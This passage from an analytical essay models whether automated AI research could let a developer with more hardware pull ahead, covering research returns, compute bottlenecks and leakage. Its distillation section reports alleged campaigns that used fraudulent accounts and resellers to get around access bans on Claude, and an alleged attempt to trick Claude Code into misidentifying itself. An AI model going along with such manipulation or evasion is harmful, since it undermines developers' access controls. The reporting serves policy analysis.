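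The return to efficiency is a version of r. The estimate uses the cost of running models rather than training them, because the running cost determines how many automated researchers a given stock of chips can support. Half the weight goes to an estimate based on the price of running open models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The other half goes to three estimates of training efficiency, including the very low one from Gundlach and colleagues. Together they imply that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year. Laboratory staff grew about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

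Capability is harder to estimate because no public list of research tasks shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of the growth to software. He estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. The resulting return is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

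This looks well above one, but the 60% depends on how common very long tasks are, and only 15 tasks in the sample took people more than four hours. If the estimate includes tasks longer than one hour, the return falls to about 1.4. It also falls to about 1.4 if extra work on one research task can never make up for a shortage on another. With both changes, the return is about 0.5 and the condition fails.

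Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of the inputs from their plausible ranges. Both returns exceeded one in 49% of them. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not, and the reverse happened in 7%. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion, since it depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. Efficiency growth was by far the most important unknown. None of the fifth of combinations with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

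Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the combinations. If efficiency is the tighter limit, research output eventually becomes proportional to the number of chips, so a developer with five times the hardware does five times the research. If capability is the tighter limit, output depends on the number of human researchers, and more chips make little difference. Tadepalli's results therefore favour the assumption that a hardware lead carries over into research, although his model leaves out experimental compute.

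The model could also understate the effect of AI that chooses research directions better than any person, because it counts such an advance only as extra efficiency on a task that AI already does.

### How short can a cycle get?

In his August 2026 paper for Forethought, Ord criticizes equations that reach infinity at a finite date for leaving out the generation time, the length of each improvement cycle. If every cycle takes at least a month, at most twelve fit in a year, and twelve finite improvements cannot add up to an infinite one.

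Infinite growth therefore requires infinitely many cycles in a finite time, so the cycles must shrink towards zero fast enough for their total length to stay finite. If the first cycle takes two years and each later one half as long as the one before, all of them fit into four years. If they take one year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, the total grows without limit even though the cycles shrink towards zero.

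Eth and Davidson had already suggested that a developer might shorten the cycle by using part of an efficiency gain to train faster. If better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient, the developer can finish a training run in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for a more powerful model. Ord agrees that this would work for a while, but expects the generation time to reach a minimum. An agent can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but that alone soon stops helping. Better pretraining takes months, and a new generation of chip-making equipment can take decades. He thinks progress could plausibly grow at a steady exponential rate at human speed, accelerate while cycles shorten, settle into a faster steady exponential, and finally plateau.

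Accelerating growth can produce a very large gap without ever becoming infinite. In an example from Ord, AI improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and growth keeps speeding up in this way. Suppose these figures describe algorithmic efficiency, and a follower with the same hardware takes the same path six months late. After one year, the leader's algorithms are about 54 times as efficient as the follower's, and after two years about 970 times.

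A minimum generation time could still limit the gap. Once both developers reach that minimum and gain the same percentage in each cycle, their algorithms improve at the same rate and the ratio between them stops rising. The ratio keeps rising only if the leader's extra hardware produces a larger percentage improvement per cycle.

Ord also doubts that measuring loop strength can show whether a runaway explosion has begun, because that depends on how the feedback behaves at levels of AI nobody has built yet. Returns could rise or fall from their current level. A measured value above one is therefore only limited evidence for an explosion, and near that threshold the measurement error is larger than the differences that matter.

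### Narrow and broad capability

The feedback loop requires only a narrow skill, improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues show that broad capability also accelerates only if each gain in algorithmic efficiency adds roughly as much to broad capability as the previous gain did. If these contributions shrink fast enough, algorithms can improve at an accelerating rate without broad capability accelerating too.

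They think near-term acceleration is more likely to be narrow, mostly in work that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics. But it might not stay narrow. An AI system good only at optimising algorithms could discover a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples, which would help in almost every field.

The choice of measure can make a narrow gain look like a general one. Ord considers the average time an AI system works before making a mistake. If the system stops making mistakes on a set of tests, this measure becomes infinite, even though the share of correct answers on those tests has only reached 100%. He also doubts that unlimited effective compute would be enough in fields where nobody can write a clear rule for scoring answers.

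A leader's advantage could therefore grow in effective compute while shrinking in general usefulness. Suppose the leader's effective compute rises from 25 to 125 times a rival's, while the number of points each doubling adds to an index of broad capability falls by half. If each doubling initially adds as many points as it does on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the gap falls from 21 points to 16.

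### From loop strength to a gap

A loop strength below one still widens the gap, up to the ceiling derived earlier. With the figures Cunningham and colleagues use, r is 1 and s is 0.56. A fivefold hardware lead then makes the leader's algorithms 5^(1/(1 − 0.56)), or about 40, times as efficient as the follower's. The effective-compute ratio is about 200, a gap of 34 index points, compared with 21 if AI did no research. At 15% per point there is no ceiling.

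These numbers depend heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown. The table keeps the 9% gain per point and the fivefold hardware lead, and assumes that research effort triples each year.

| Annual growth in efficiency | Return to research (r) | Threshold per index point | Loop strength at 9% per point | Ceiling on the gap, in index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 | 27 |
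| 3-fold | 1 | 15% | 0.56 | 34 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% | 0.64 | 44 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 | none |

Every growth rate in the first column is a published estimate. If the highest is correct, the same staff survey implies that AI progress is already accelerating by itself. Google DeepMind's steady progress is hard to reconcile with that, although the speed-up METR found at Anthropic fits it better.

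Other reasonable assumptions change the ceiling just as much. If the fourfold uplift only doubles research effort, the 34 points fall to 25. If the leader's larger training runs also make its automated researchers better, as Cunningham and colleagues assume in their model, the 34 points rise to 48. All of these figures also assume no leakage and no shortage of chips for experiments. The 34 points therefore illustrate what a moderate loop could do and are not a forecast.

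The formula also treats s as constant, but the gain per point seems to rise as models improve. The leader would then have a stronger loop than the follower at any given moment, and the ceiling would understate the gap. The time lag is a more useful measure in this case. With a fivefold hardware lead, hardware growth of 3.3-fold a year and no leakage, the follower is up to 16 months behind. If AI research becomes self-sustaining at a particular level of capability, the leader could reach that level earlier by the same margin.

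## What happens if research is limited by compute for experiments and training?

The ceilings calculated so far assume that chips for experiments never run short. That may be wrong, because researchers rarely know whether an idea works until they have used chips to train a model with it. A developer with a fixed stock of hardware can use AI to design better experiments and keep the chips busy overnight, but after that more researchers may add little. Progress on the same chips would then slow down as good ideas get harder to find.

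### How well can researchers replace chips?

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, and a cost-minimising laboratory responds by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above one and complements if it is below one. When they are complements, a shortage of either limits research however much there is of the other.

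The standard formula for research effort with a constant σ is

R = [γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

K is research compute, L is research labour by people or AI, and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is one, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), which several earlier examples used with γ = 0.5. The table shows how much research effort rises as labour grows, with compute fixed and γ = 0.5.

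| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

With ten times the labour, the highest result is only 2.4 times the lowest, but with a thousand times the labour, it is more than a hundred times the lowest. Evidence from years when labour and compute grew at similar rates is therefore of little use for predicting what would happen with vastly more AI researchers.

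In the two-developer model, the research response, s, shrinks as AI improves if the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ, is below one. If AI supplies all the labour and σ is 0.83, s falls from 0.5 to 0.39 when labour grows tenfold and to 0.20 when it grows a thousandfold. As labour keeps growing, s and the loop strength both fall towards zero, whatever the return to research. A software intelligence explosion would then be possible only if ideas got easier to find as algorithms improved, and in that case human researchers could have set one off without AI.

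### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first estimate of σ for frontier AI laboratories. Their data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They measured how much compute per employee rose as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their estimate of 2.58 would make compute and researchers easy to substitute for each other, so the bottleneck would be weak.

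But researchers may have to test new methods on models close in size to the largest ones, which have grown enormously. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version of their analysis, replacing research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which they calculated by dividing research compute by the compute used to train the company's models. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Their theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

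The answers differ because a unit of compute became cheaper relative to wages, while an experiment at the frontier became more expensive. Laboratories spent a growing share of their money on compute by either measure. If compute was getting cheaper, they were probably using it to replace other inputs. If it was getting more expensive, they probably couldn't do without it.

The data are too weak to decide between the two. Laboratories don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always one-third of training compute, the ratio that a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year implies that research compute was about nine times training compute, although it counts only final runs as training. The results would be biased if the true ratio changed over time, but not if it was constant at a value other than one-third.

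This assumption is especially damaging to the second estimate because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year. Once the calculation controls for training compute, only headcount can still vary with prices. The near-zero elasticity therefore provides no independent evidence of how laboratories used research compute.

The first estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. It stays between 1.5 and 2.8 in most of Whitfill and Wu's checks, but a different price calculation lowers it to 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold and statistically close to it. Both versions treat researchers as interchangeable, so neither can capture the effect of AI that thinks faster or better than people.

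### Cheaper and smaller experiments

Before this study, sceptics of an intelligence explosion had to use estimates of σ from other industries. An estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing implies that even unlimited AI labour could make AI software improve only about six times as fast as it does now. Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that any limit below tenfold is implausible. Abundant AI labour could optimise every part of the training process, stop failing experiments early and test far more ideas on small models, which has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

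Davidson also points out that the manufacturing estimates come from settings where labour per unit of capital varied about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would raise it by many orders of magnitude. Companies also substitute between labour and capital more easily when they have years to reorganise, and fast AI researchers might reorganise in days or weeks. He thinks σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1, so the bottleneck would matter only in the later stages of an explosion. The table suggests it would matter somewhat earlier, since with a thousand times the labour, a σ of 0.83 gives only a third as much research effort as a σ of 1.

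Davidson argues that research depends on experiments, and that better algorithms let researchers run more of them without more chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. This doesn't help if experiments have to use models close to the frontier. But over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell sharply. If algorithmic progress depended on those experiments, it should have slowed, and Davidson sees no sign that it did.

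Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, replies that "small" experiments have grown. An experiment on a few hundred H100 chips is small compared with training GPT-4, but far larger than anything most researchers could run a few years earlier. Laboratories may therefore need larger experiments as their models grow, even if they don't need many at full size. Davidson himself gives only a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

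The AI Futures Project arrived at a specific number for the bottleneck. It estimates that a thousand times the research talent, with every AI researcher as good as the best human, would speed up progress only 25 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, explain the calculation, which multiplies four guesses:

- If everyone works 30 times as fast, each researcher has one-thirtieth as much compute per hour of thought. They estimate that this cuts the benefit to 22% of 30, or about 7.
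- Running 30 times as many researchers adds a factor of 3.
- Raising every researcher to the level of the best adds a factor of 2.5.
- Copies of one AI share blind spots, which takes away roughly half of the gain.

The resulting speed-up is 26, with a 90% interval from 8 to 139. It depends heavily on the 22% figure, which assumes that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work at 40% of their present pace. Six AI safety researchers had put that pace at 60% in an informal poll, but Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered it because frontier research uses more compute. Another of their methods gave a speed-up of 417, which they rejected as too high. The AI Futures Project published a new model in December 2025, but this estimate still illustrates how much a plausible bottleneck could reduce the speed-up.

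The AI Futures Project cites OpenAI's budget as support, saying the company spends six times as much on compute as on labour. Taken literally, that budget implies a much tighter bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues use the standard result that if a company minimises its costs, an input's share of spending equals the percentage gain in output from 1% more of that input. Labour's share here is one-seventh, so if σ equals one, a thousandfold increase in labour would multiply research effort by only 2.7. The true figure should be higher, because much of OpenAI's compute serves customers rather than research.

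### Algorithms that pay off at scale

Hardware could limit progress even if experiments needed no compute, because some algorithms save much more compute in large models than in small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of the efficiency gains in language models between 2012 and 2023. They started with a small Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much extra compute the model needed to perform as well. Most of the newer components each saved less than half the compute, and all of them together gave less than a tenfold efficiency gain.

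Next they compared Transformers of various sizes with the LSTM, an older design that the Transformer replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If that trend continues up to the training compute of a typical notable model in 2023, the Transformer's advantage is 352-fold. A better balance between model size and training data contributes a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360, roughly half the figure that Tadepalli used. On a log scale, the Transformer and the better balance account for 88% of the combined gain.

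Most of the apparently steady progress may therefore have come from two discoveries that helped more as hardware grew. The efficiency of a series of ever larger modern Transformers rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't rise at all when measured against a slightly older kind of Transformer, because the newer kind needs half as much compute as the older one at every size.

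A developer whose hardware stopped growing would lose the progress that comes from hardware growth. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that the return to research would then be lower than estimates based on historical data.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho questions how widely these results apply. The experiments used tiny models, so the conclusion about large models assumes the trend continues up to about 100,000 times as much compute. Ho thinks better training data also explain much of the measured progress. In the year before his February 2026 article, capabilities rose although training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by algorithms whose benefits depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues did not test datasets, and their study covers only the period before reasoning models,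 which work through a problem at length before answering.

An algorithm that helps only at large scale is also different from one that researchers can discover only at large scale. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago combined three methods that work at any scale and got a 3.5-fold gain in a small model. They compared this with gains of 10- to 50-fold from methods that depend on large amounts of compute, and concluded that laboratories had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate the biggest advances.

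Some commenters on the LessWrong copy of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* dispute that conclusion. One points out that researchers first found the three largest advances on the team's list, including the Transformer, in experiments about ten million times smaller than the leading training runs of 2025. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's performance from runs a thousand times smaller. If the commenters are right, a follower with a modest cluster can discover an algorithm that only the leader has the hardware to use fully.

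Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories may have found methods suited to large training runs because they were scaling up. A developer that expects far more hardware next year has little reason to look for methods that work best in small runs. If hardware stopped growing, researchers might look for ways to get more out of small runs, as academics already do. Past progress that depended on scale would then be a poor guide to what AI could discover with a fixed supply of chips.

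DeepSeek is a partial test of how much compute a follower can save, because export controls gave it a reason to economise. According to Josephson, the final training run of its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with about 31 million on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. But Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most helpful methods work best at large scale, so the leader could gain even more from them.

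### Weaker feedback, but a more valuable hardware lead

A shortage of research compute weakens the feedback from better AI to faster research and makes the leader's extra chips harder to replace. Suppose both sides have a thousand times today's research labour and the leader has five times the follower's research compute. The formula above then gives the leader only 1.08 times the follower's research effort if σ is 2, 2.2 times if σ is 1, 3.5 times if σ is 0.83, and almost exactly 5 times if σ is 0.5.

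One of the LessWrong critics similarly estimates that a fivefold cut in a follower's compute would slow its algorithmic progress about twofold while people do the research, but about 3.5-fold once AI does all of it, because the same chips have to run both the experiments and the AI researchers. A comment under *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, the LessWrong version of Davidson's essay, considers a different bottleneck, in which extra labour can multiply the pace of progress only up to some maximum but extra compute always helps. Two developers with abundant AI labour would both reach that maximum, and any remaining difference in their pace would come from compute.

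The next table shows how this affects the long-run gap, assuming a fivefold hardware lead, a return to research of one and no leakage.

| What limits research | Ratio of algorithmic efficiency | Ratio of effective compute | Gap in index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and compute equally, with equal staff and no AI research | 2.2 | 11 | 16 |
| Research compute, with abundant AI labour | 5 | 25 | 21 |
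| No shortage of compute, research response of 0.5 | 25 | 125 | 31 |
| Near-frontier experiments, with each side training the largest models it can | 1 | 5 | 10 |

A hard limit on research compute prevents the gap from growing indefinitely at a fixed hardware ratio. The gap is still 21 points, compared with 16 when people do the research, because developers with equal staff differ less in research effort than developers that depend on chips.

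The last row is much worse for the leader. Whitfill and Wu define the number of near-frontier experiments as research compute divided by training compute. A leader with five times as much of both can run no more of these experiments than the follower, so its extra compute lets it train larger models but doesn't speed up its research. It could run five times as many by training models only as large as the follower's. Its algorithms would then become five times as efficient, but it would lose its advantage in training compute, and the gap would still be about 10 points. Whether experiments have to keep growing with the largest models therefore matters at least as much to the leader as the value of σ.

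A tighter compute bottleneck also makes it harder for a follower to compensate with people. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that, for very fast AI researchers, having four times as many would multiply the pace of research by about 1.6, and having five times the compute would multiply it by about 1.9. If extra people had a similar effect, a country with a large pool of talent could make up much of its disadvantage in research, though not in training. If AI labour became abundant on both sides, the extra people would make little difference.

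### When shared algorithms favour the leader

So far, a lead in algorithms has required the leader to know something that the follower doesn't. If algorithms pay off more at scale, the leader can gain more from an algorithm that both of them use. An appendix to the paper by Cunningham and colleagues gives an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

T is training compute, A is the quality of the available algorithms, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Capability is measured on the same kind of scale as effective compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. Beyond that point, the developer needs more hardware to benefit from them. Suppose the leader trains on 500 units of compute and the follower on 100, and all algorithms are public.

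| Quality of shared algorithms (A) | Follower's capability | Leader's capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,000 | 25,000 | 5 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 5 |
| 300 | 10,000 | 150,000 | 15 |
| 500 or more | 10,000 | 250,000 | 25 |

The follower stops improving when A reaches 100, but the leader keeps improving until A reaches 500. Once both reach these limits, each side's capability is T², so a fivefold compute ratio gives a 25-fold difference. If that has the same effect as a 25-fold ratio of effective compute, the gap is 21 index points. Two developers that keep all their algorithms secret and have abundant AI labour but limited research compute would have the same gap. Stealing more algorithms wouldn't help the follower. It would have to wait until its hardware matched what the leader has now, which takes 16 months if hardware grows 3.3-fold a year.

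In this example, the gap widens from 10 points to 21 and then stops growing, without any feedback from AI to research. A sudden supply of good algorithms could cause such a widening, whether they came from automated research or from universities. An observer could easily mistake the widening for a compounding lead.

Real algorithms are less extreme. The trend that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate implies that a developer with five times the compute gets about 1.7 times as large an efficiency gain from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, which would turn a compute ratio of 5 into an effective ratio of nearly 9. Adding this to the 10-point gap from hardware would count it twice, because nearly all the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index are Transformers and its slope already includes their greater benefit at scale. The gap would widen further only if new algorithms favoured large models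 even more than Transformers do.

### Experiments that could settle the question

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued that the debate needed experiments more than further modelling. They proposed giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. They also wanted to separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms, and to test whether methods that work in small training runs keep working in large ones. This last test is expensive because it requires frontier-sized training runs, which few organisations can afford.

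Gundlach and colleagues have done a small version of the scaling test, but nobody has published the randomised test. Cunningham and colleagues still described the evidence on substitution as inconclusive in September 2026. In the METR experiment, agents stopped making progress on NanoGPT after spending a few thousand dollars, but that budget paid for both their own thinking and their experiments, so we can't tell whether they ran short of ideas or of compute.

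Cunningham and colleagues propose two cheaper methods. One is to survey research managers on how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If doubling both speeds up progress by more than the product of the two separate speedups, researchers and compute are complements. But the answers would have to be very precise to distinguish between values of σ. With equal weights on researchers and compute, doubling the researchers multiplies research effort by 1.33 if σ is 0.5, by 1.41 if it is 1, and by 1.46 if it is 2.

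The other approach is to run the randomised experiment with AI agents instead of people. A laboratory could then vary labour a thousandfold while holding experimental compute fixed. At that scale, the same three elasticities imply 2-fold, 32-fold and 266-fold gains.

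## How fast do the leader's advances reach the follower?

For developers with separate algorithms, the gaps calculated so far depend on the leader keeping its discoveries to itself. In practice, many discoveries leak to rivals. The leader's algorithmic lead therefore depends on how fast it makes discoveries compared with how fast the follower picks them up. Chinese developers seem to get the outputs of released American models within weeks or months. There is much less evidence on how fast the methods behind those models spread.

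### Papers, people and published models

The AI Futures Project calls algorithmic secrets "leaky". It argues that researchers can learn a lot about a rival's model by talking to it, or by reading its model card (the developer's published description) and the papers about it. Companies also hire away each other's best researchers with higher salaries, then question them about technical secrets. The project thinks this borrowing, which goes both ways between the United States and China, explains why all the big companies are within about a year of each other.

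Companies could also stay close by making the same discoveries independently. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* agrees that most advances quickly spread to the other country or get stolen. But Scott Alexander, who wrote it, also worked on *AI 2027*, so this is not an independent opinion. He describes a Chinese strategy of using smuggled chips and stolen technology to keep its lag to one or two years instead of four or five.

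A released model also shows rivals what is possible. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model in September 2024 and hid the model's full reasoning from users. Four months later, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, with a paper on how it was trained. Knowing that an approach works helps a follower choose which experiments to run, which is especially valuable if it has few resources to spend on failures. But US agencies say DeepSeek also trained R1 on the outputs of American models, so the quick release may not be due to that knowledge alone.

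Many advances now pass from the follower to the leader through published weights, the learned numbers that make up a finished model. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' code and weights. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American company Thinking Machines used training data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its own model, Inkling.

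If the leader uses everything the follower discovers and shares nothing in return, the gap widens, but only slightly. With a fivefold hardware lead, a return to research of one and no AI research, the ceiling on the algorithmic ratio rises from 5 to at most 6, which adds about one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The true gain should be smaller, because a follower mostly rediscovers what the leader already knows. Anthropic also says Chinese laboratories seem to be keeping their best models proprietary, so the leader may be getting fewer of the follower's discoveries.

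Theft can transfer much more at once. Stolen weights give the follower a finished model, and stolen code can reveal how to train the next one. But a single theft closes the gap only temporarily, so a follower that relies on theft has to keep stealing. In the earlier example with moderate feedback, two developers that started with identical algorithms were 14-fold apart after a year.

### Distillation

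The best-documented form of leakage is distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract capabilities from Claude. In June it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for the same purpose between April and June (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). By September, queries linked to Alibaba had reached 151 million (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*).

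| Date of the allegation | Developer | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | nearly 29 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | 151 million |

The September figure may include the exchanges from June. Some of the increase may also reflect better detection.

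Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

Most of the requests were about coding, using software tools and reasoning over long tasks. Some developers collected Claude's answers as training examples, and others used it to generate tens of thousands of tasks for their own models to train on. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished response.

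The MiniMax campaign shows how quickly a follower can start copying a new model. Anthropic detected the campaign while it was still running, and then released a new Claude model. Within 24 hours of the release, MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model, though it still had to train on what it collected.

### How much has distillation contributed?

The strongest claim comes from the US government. In a joint cybersecurity advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese companies of copying American models and describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, and reports about Kimi K3's training appeared in July. If the allegation is right, some of the leader's newest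 capabilities reached a competing model in under two months.

Part of Anthropic's next report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), fits this. It mentions one case of illicit distillation that involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model. According to a news report on the website of radio station 93.5 The Lloyd, Anthropic said it had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories over the period covered.

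But the government's account has at least one mistake. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, although OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then the dates are wrong.

Given these volumes, distillation also seems unable to replace most of a model's training. If an average exchange contains 2,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), 151 million exchanges yield about 300 billion tokens. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion, about fifty times as many. Distilled data are therefore more useful in the later stages of training, where fewer good examples can teach a model to reason or write code. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would contain only 0.3 billion tokens. Distillation can't account for much of DeepSeek's progress unless those exchanges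 were unusually valuable or the company took far more from other companies, as the agencies allege.

Anthropic says Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models, which is a weaker claim than saying distillation is the core of that progress. It also says large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. If so, a follower with less hardware would be slower at copying as well as at research, so export controls could protect the leader's algorithms to some degree.

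Still, the follower has a strong incentive to copy. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) combined. At a hardware ratio of ten, a follower that had to make every discovery itself would eventually fall 30 index points behind, even if AI did no research.

### Replies and other evidence

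DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared in February. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in June. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He attributes the accusations to American anxiety about losing technological dominance and says the whole industry uses distillation.

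Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and often legitimate, and companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is over whether Chinese developers had permission and how much they gained. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, Washington has used the issue to align Congress and the executive branch behind a common policy.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, and outsiders can't inspect the account data behind them. But OpenAI has made a similar accusation. According to Just Security, it told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. Anthropic also cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese laboratories distil to avoid building their own data pipelines. Several Chinese developers therefore very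 likely copied American models on a large scale. It is much harder to establish how far behind they would be if they hadn't.

### Adding leakage to the two-developer model

Suppose that each year the follower learns, through leakage, a fixed fraction of the advances it is missing. Let *x* be the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's algorithmic efficiency to the follower's, and let leakage shrink *x* at a continuous rate d per year. If d is 0.69, leakage alone would halve *x* in a year.

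The leader's own research widens the gap because it has more hardware, but its next ideas are also harder to find. If the two sides' research is progressing at broadly similar rates, the change in the gap is approximately

dx/dt = γλ ln k − γ(β − λs)x − dx

(On the left, dx/dt is the usual symbol for a rate of change. On the right, dx means d times *x*.) Here γ is the current yearly growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, and the other symbols are the same as in the model without leakage. The first term is the advantage from extra hardware. The second is the growing difficulty of ideas, less the extra help that the leader gets from better AI. The third is leakage. The gap stops changing when

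x = γλ ln k / (γ(β − λs) + d)

This approximation is derived here and does not come from the literature. With d = 0, it gives the same ceiling as before.

The next table assumes a fivefold hardware lead, λ and β of one, a research response of 0.5 and a threefold yearly gain in the leader's algorithms. The approximation overstates the gap when leakage is fast, because the follower's own research is then much slower than the leader's. The last column gives the solution to the full equation instead.

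| Time for leakage to halve the algorithmic gap | Leakage rate (d) | Index-point gap, approximate | Index-point gap, full equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leakage | 0 | 31 | 31 |
| 5 years | 0.14 | 27 | 27 |
| 1 year | 0.69 | 20 | 17 |
| 6 months | 1.39 | 16 | 14 |
| 3 months | 2.77 | 14 | 12 |

Hardware alone accounts for a little over 10 points in every row. Leakage that halves the algorithmic gap every six months removes more than 80% of the lead that comes from separate algorithms. When algorithms improve threefold every year, leakage that takes five years to halve the gap has little effect.

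Nobody seems to have measured d directly. The AI Futures Project's view that companies stay within about a year of each other fits a half-life of a year or less, but it also fits other explanations. Different kinds of knowledge probably leak at different rates. For example, a follower can copy a model's coding style from its answers, but those answers don't reveal how the leader made pretraining more efficient. Some leaked methods may help the follower less than the leader because they work best at large scale.

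### Leakage has to keep up with progress

The gap stays the same if the pace of progress (γ) and the rate of leakage (d) both double, but it grows if only γ doubles. With a one-year half-life, doubling γ alone raises the gap from 17 points to 21 in the full equation. Lengthening the half-life to two years at the original pace would have the same effect.

If discoveries reach the follower after a fixed delay, the leader's advantage in algorithms grows as progress speeds up. With a six-month delay, the leader is 1.7-fold ahead when algorithms improve threefold a year and threefold ahead when they improve ninefold a year. At that faster rate, the follower would have to cut the delay to three months to stay only 1.7-fold behind.

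The delay is hard to shorten if it comes from people. A researcher who changes jobs takes months to move, and faster discovery doesn't by itself make laboratories publish papers faster. Distillation could speed up more easily, since a follower can switch to a new model within a day, but the follower still needs time and chips to train on that model's outputs.

When loop strength is above one, the gap grows without limit if γ(λs − β) exceeds d. If λ and β are both one and the research response is 1.2, loop strength is 1.2. With a leakage half-life of one year, leakage then contains the gap until the leader's algorithms are improving about 32-fold a year. But γ keeps rising in such a loop, even on fixed hardware, so a constant leakage rate can only postpone the divergence. Leakage that accelerates along with research could prevent it.

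### If the follower uses the leader's models for research

A follower can also benefit from the leader's models by using them in its own research rather than copying them. The US agencies say MiniMax used the coding agent Claude Code to write, analyse and refine its internal software. According to their advisory, MiniMax also tried to trick the agent into believing that Claude Code was a MiniMax product.

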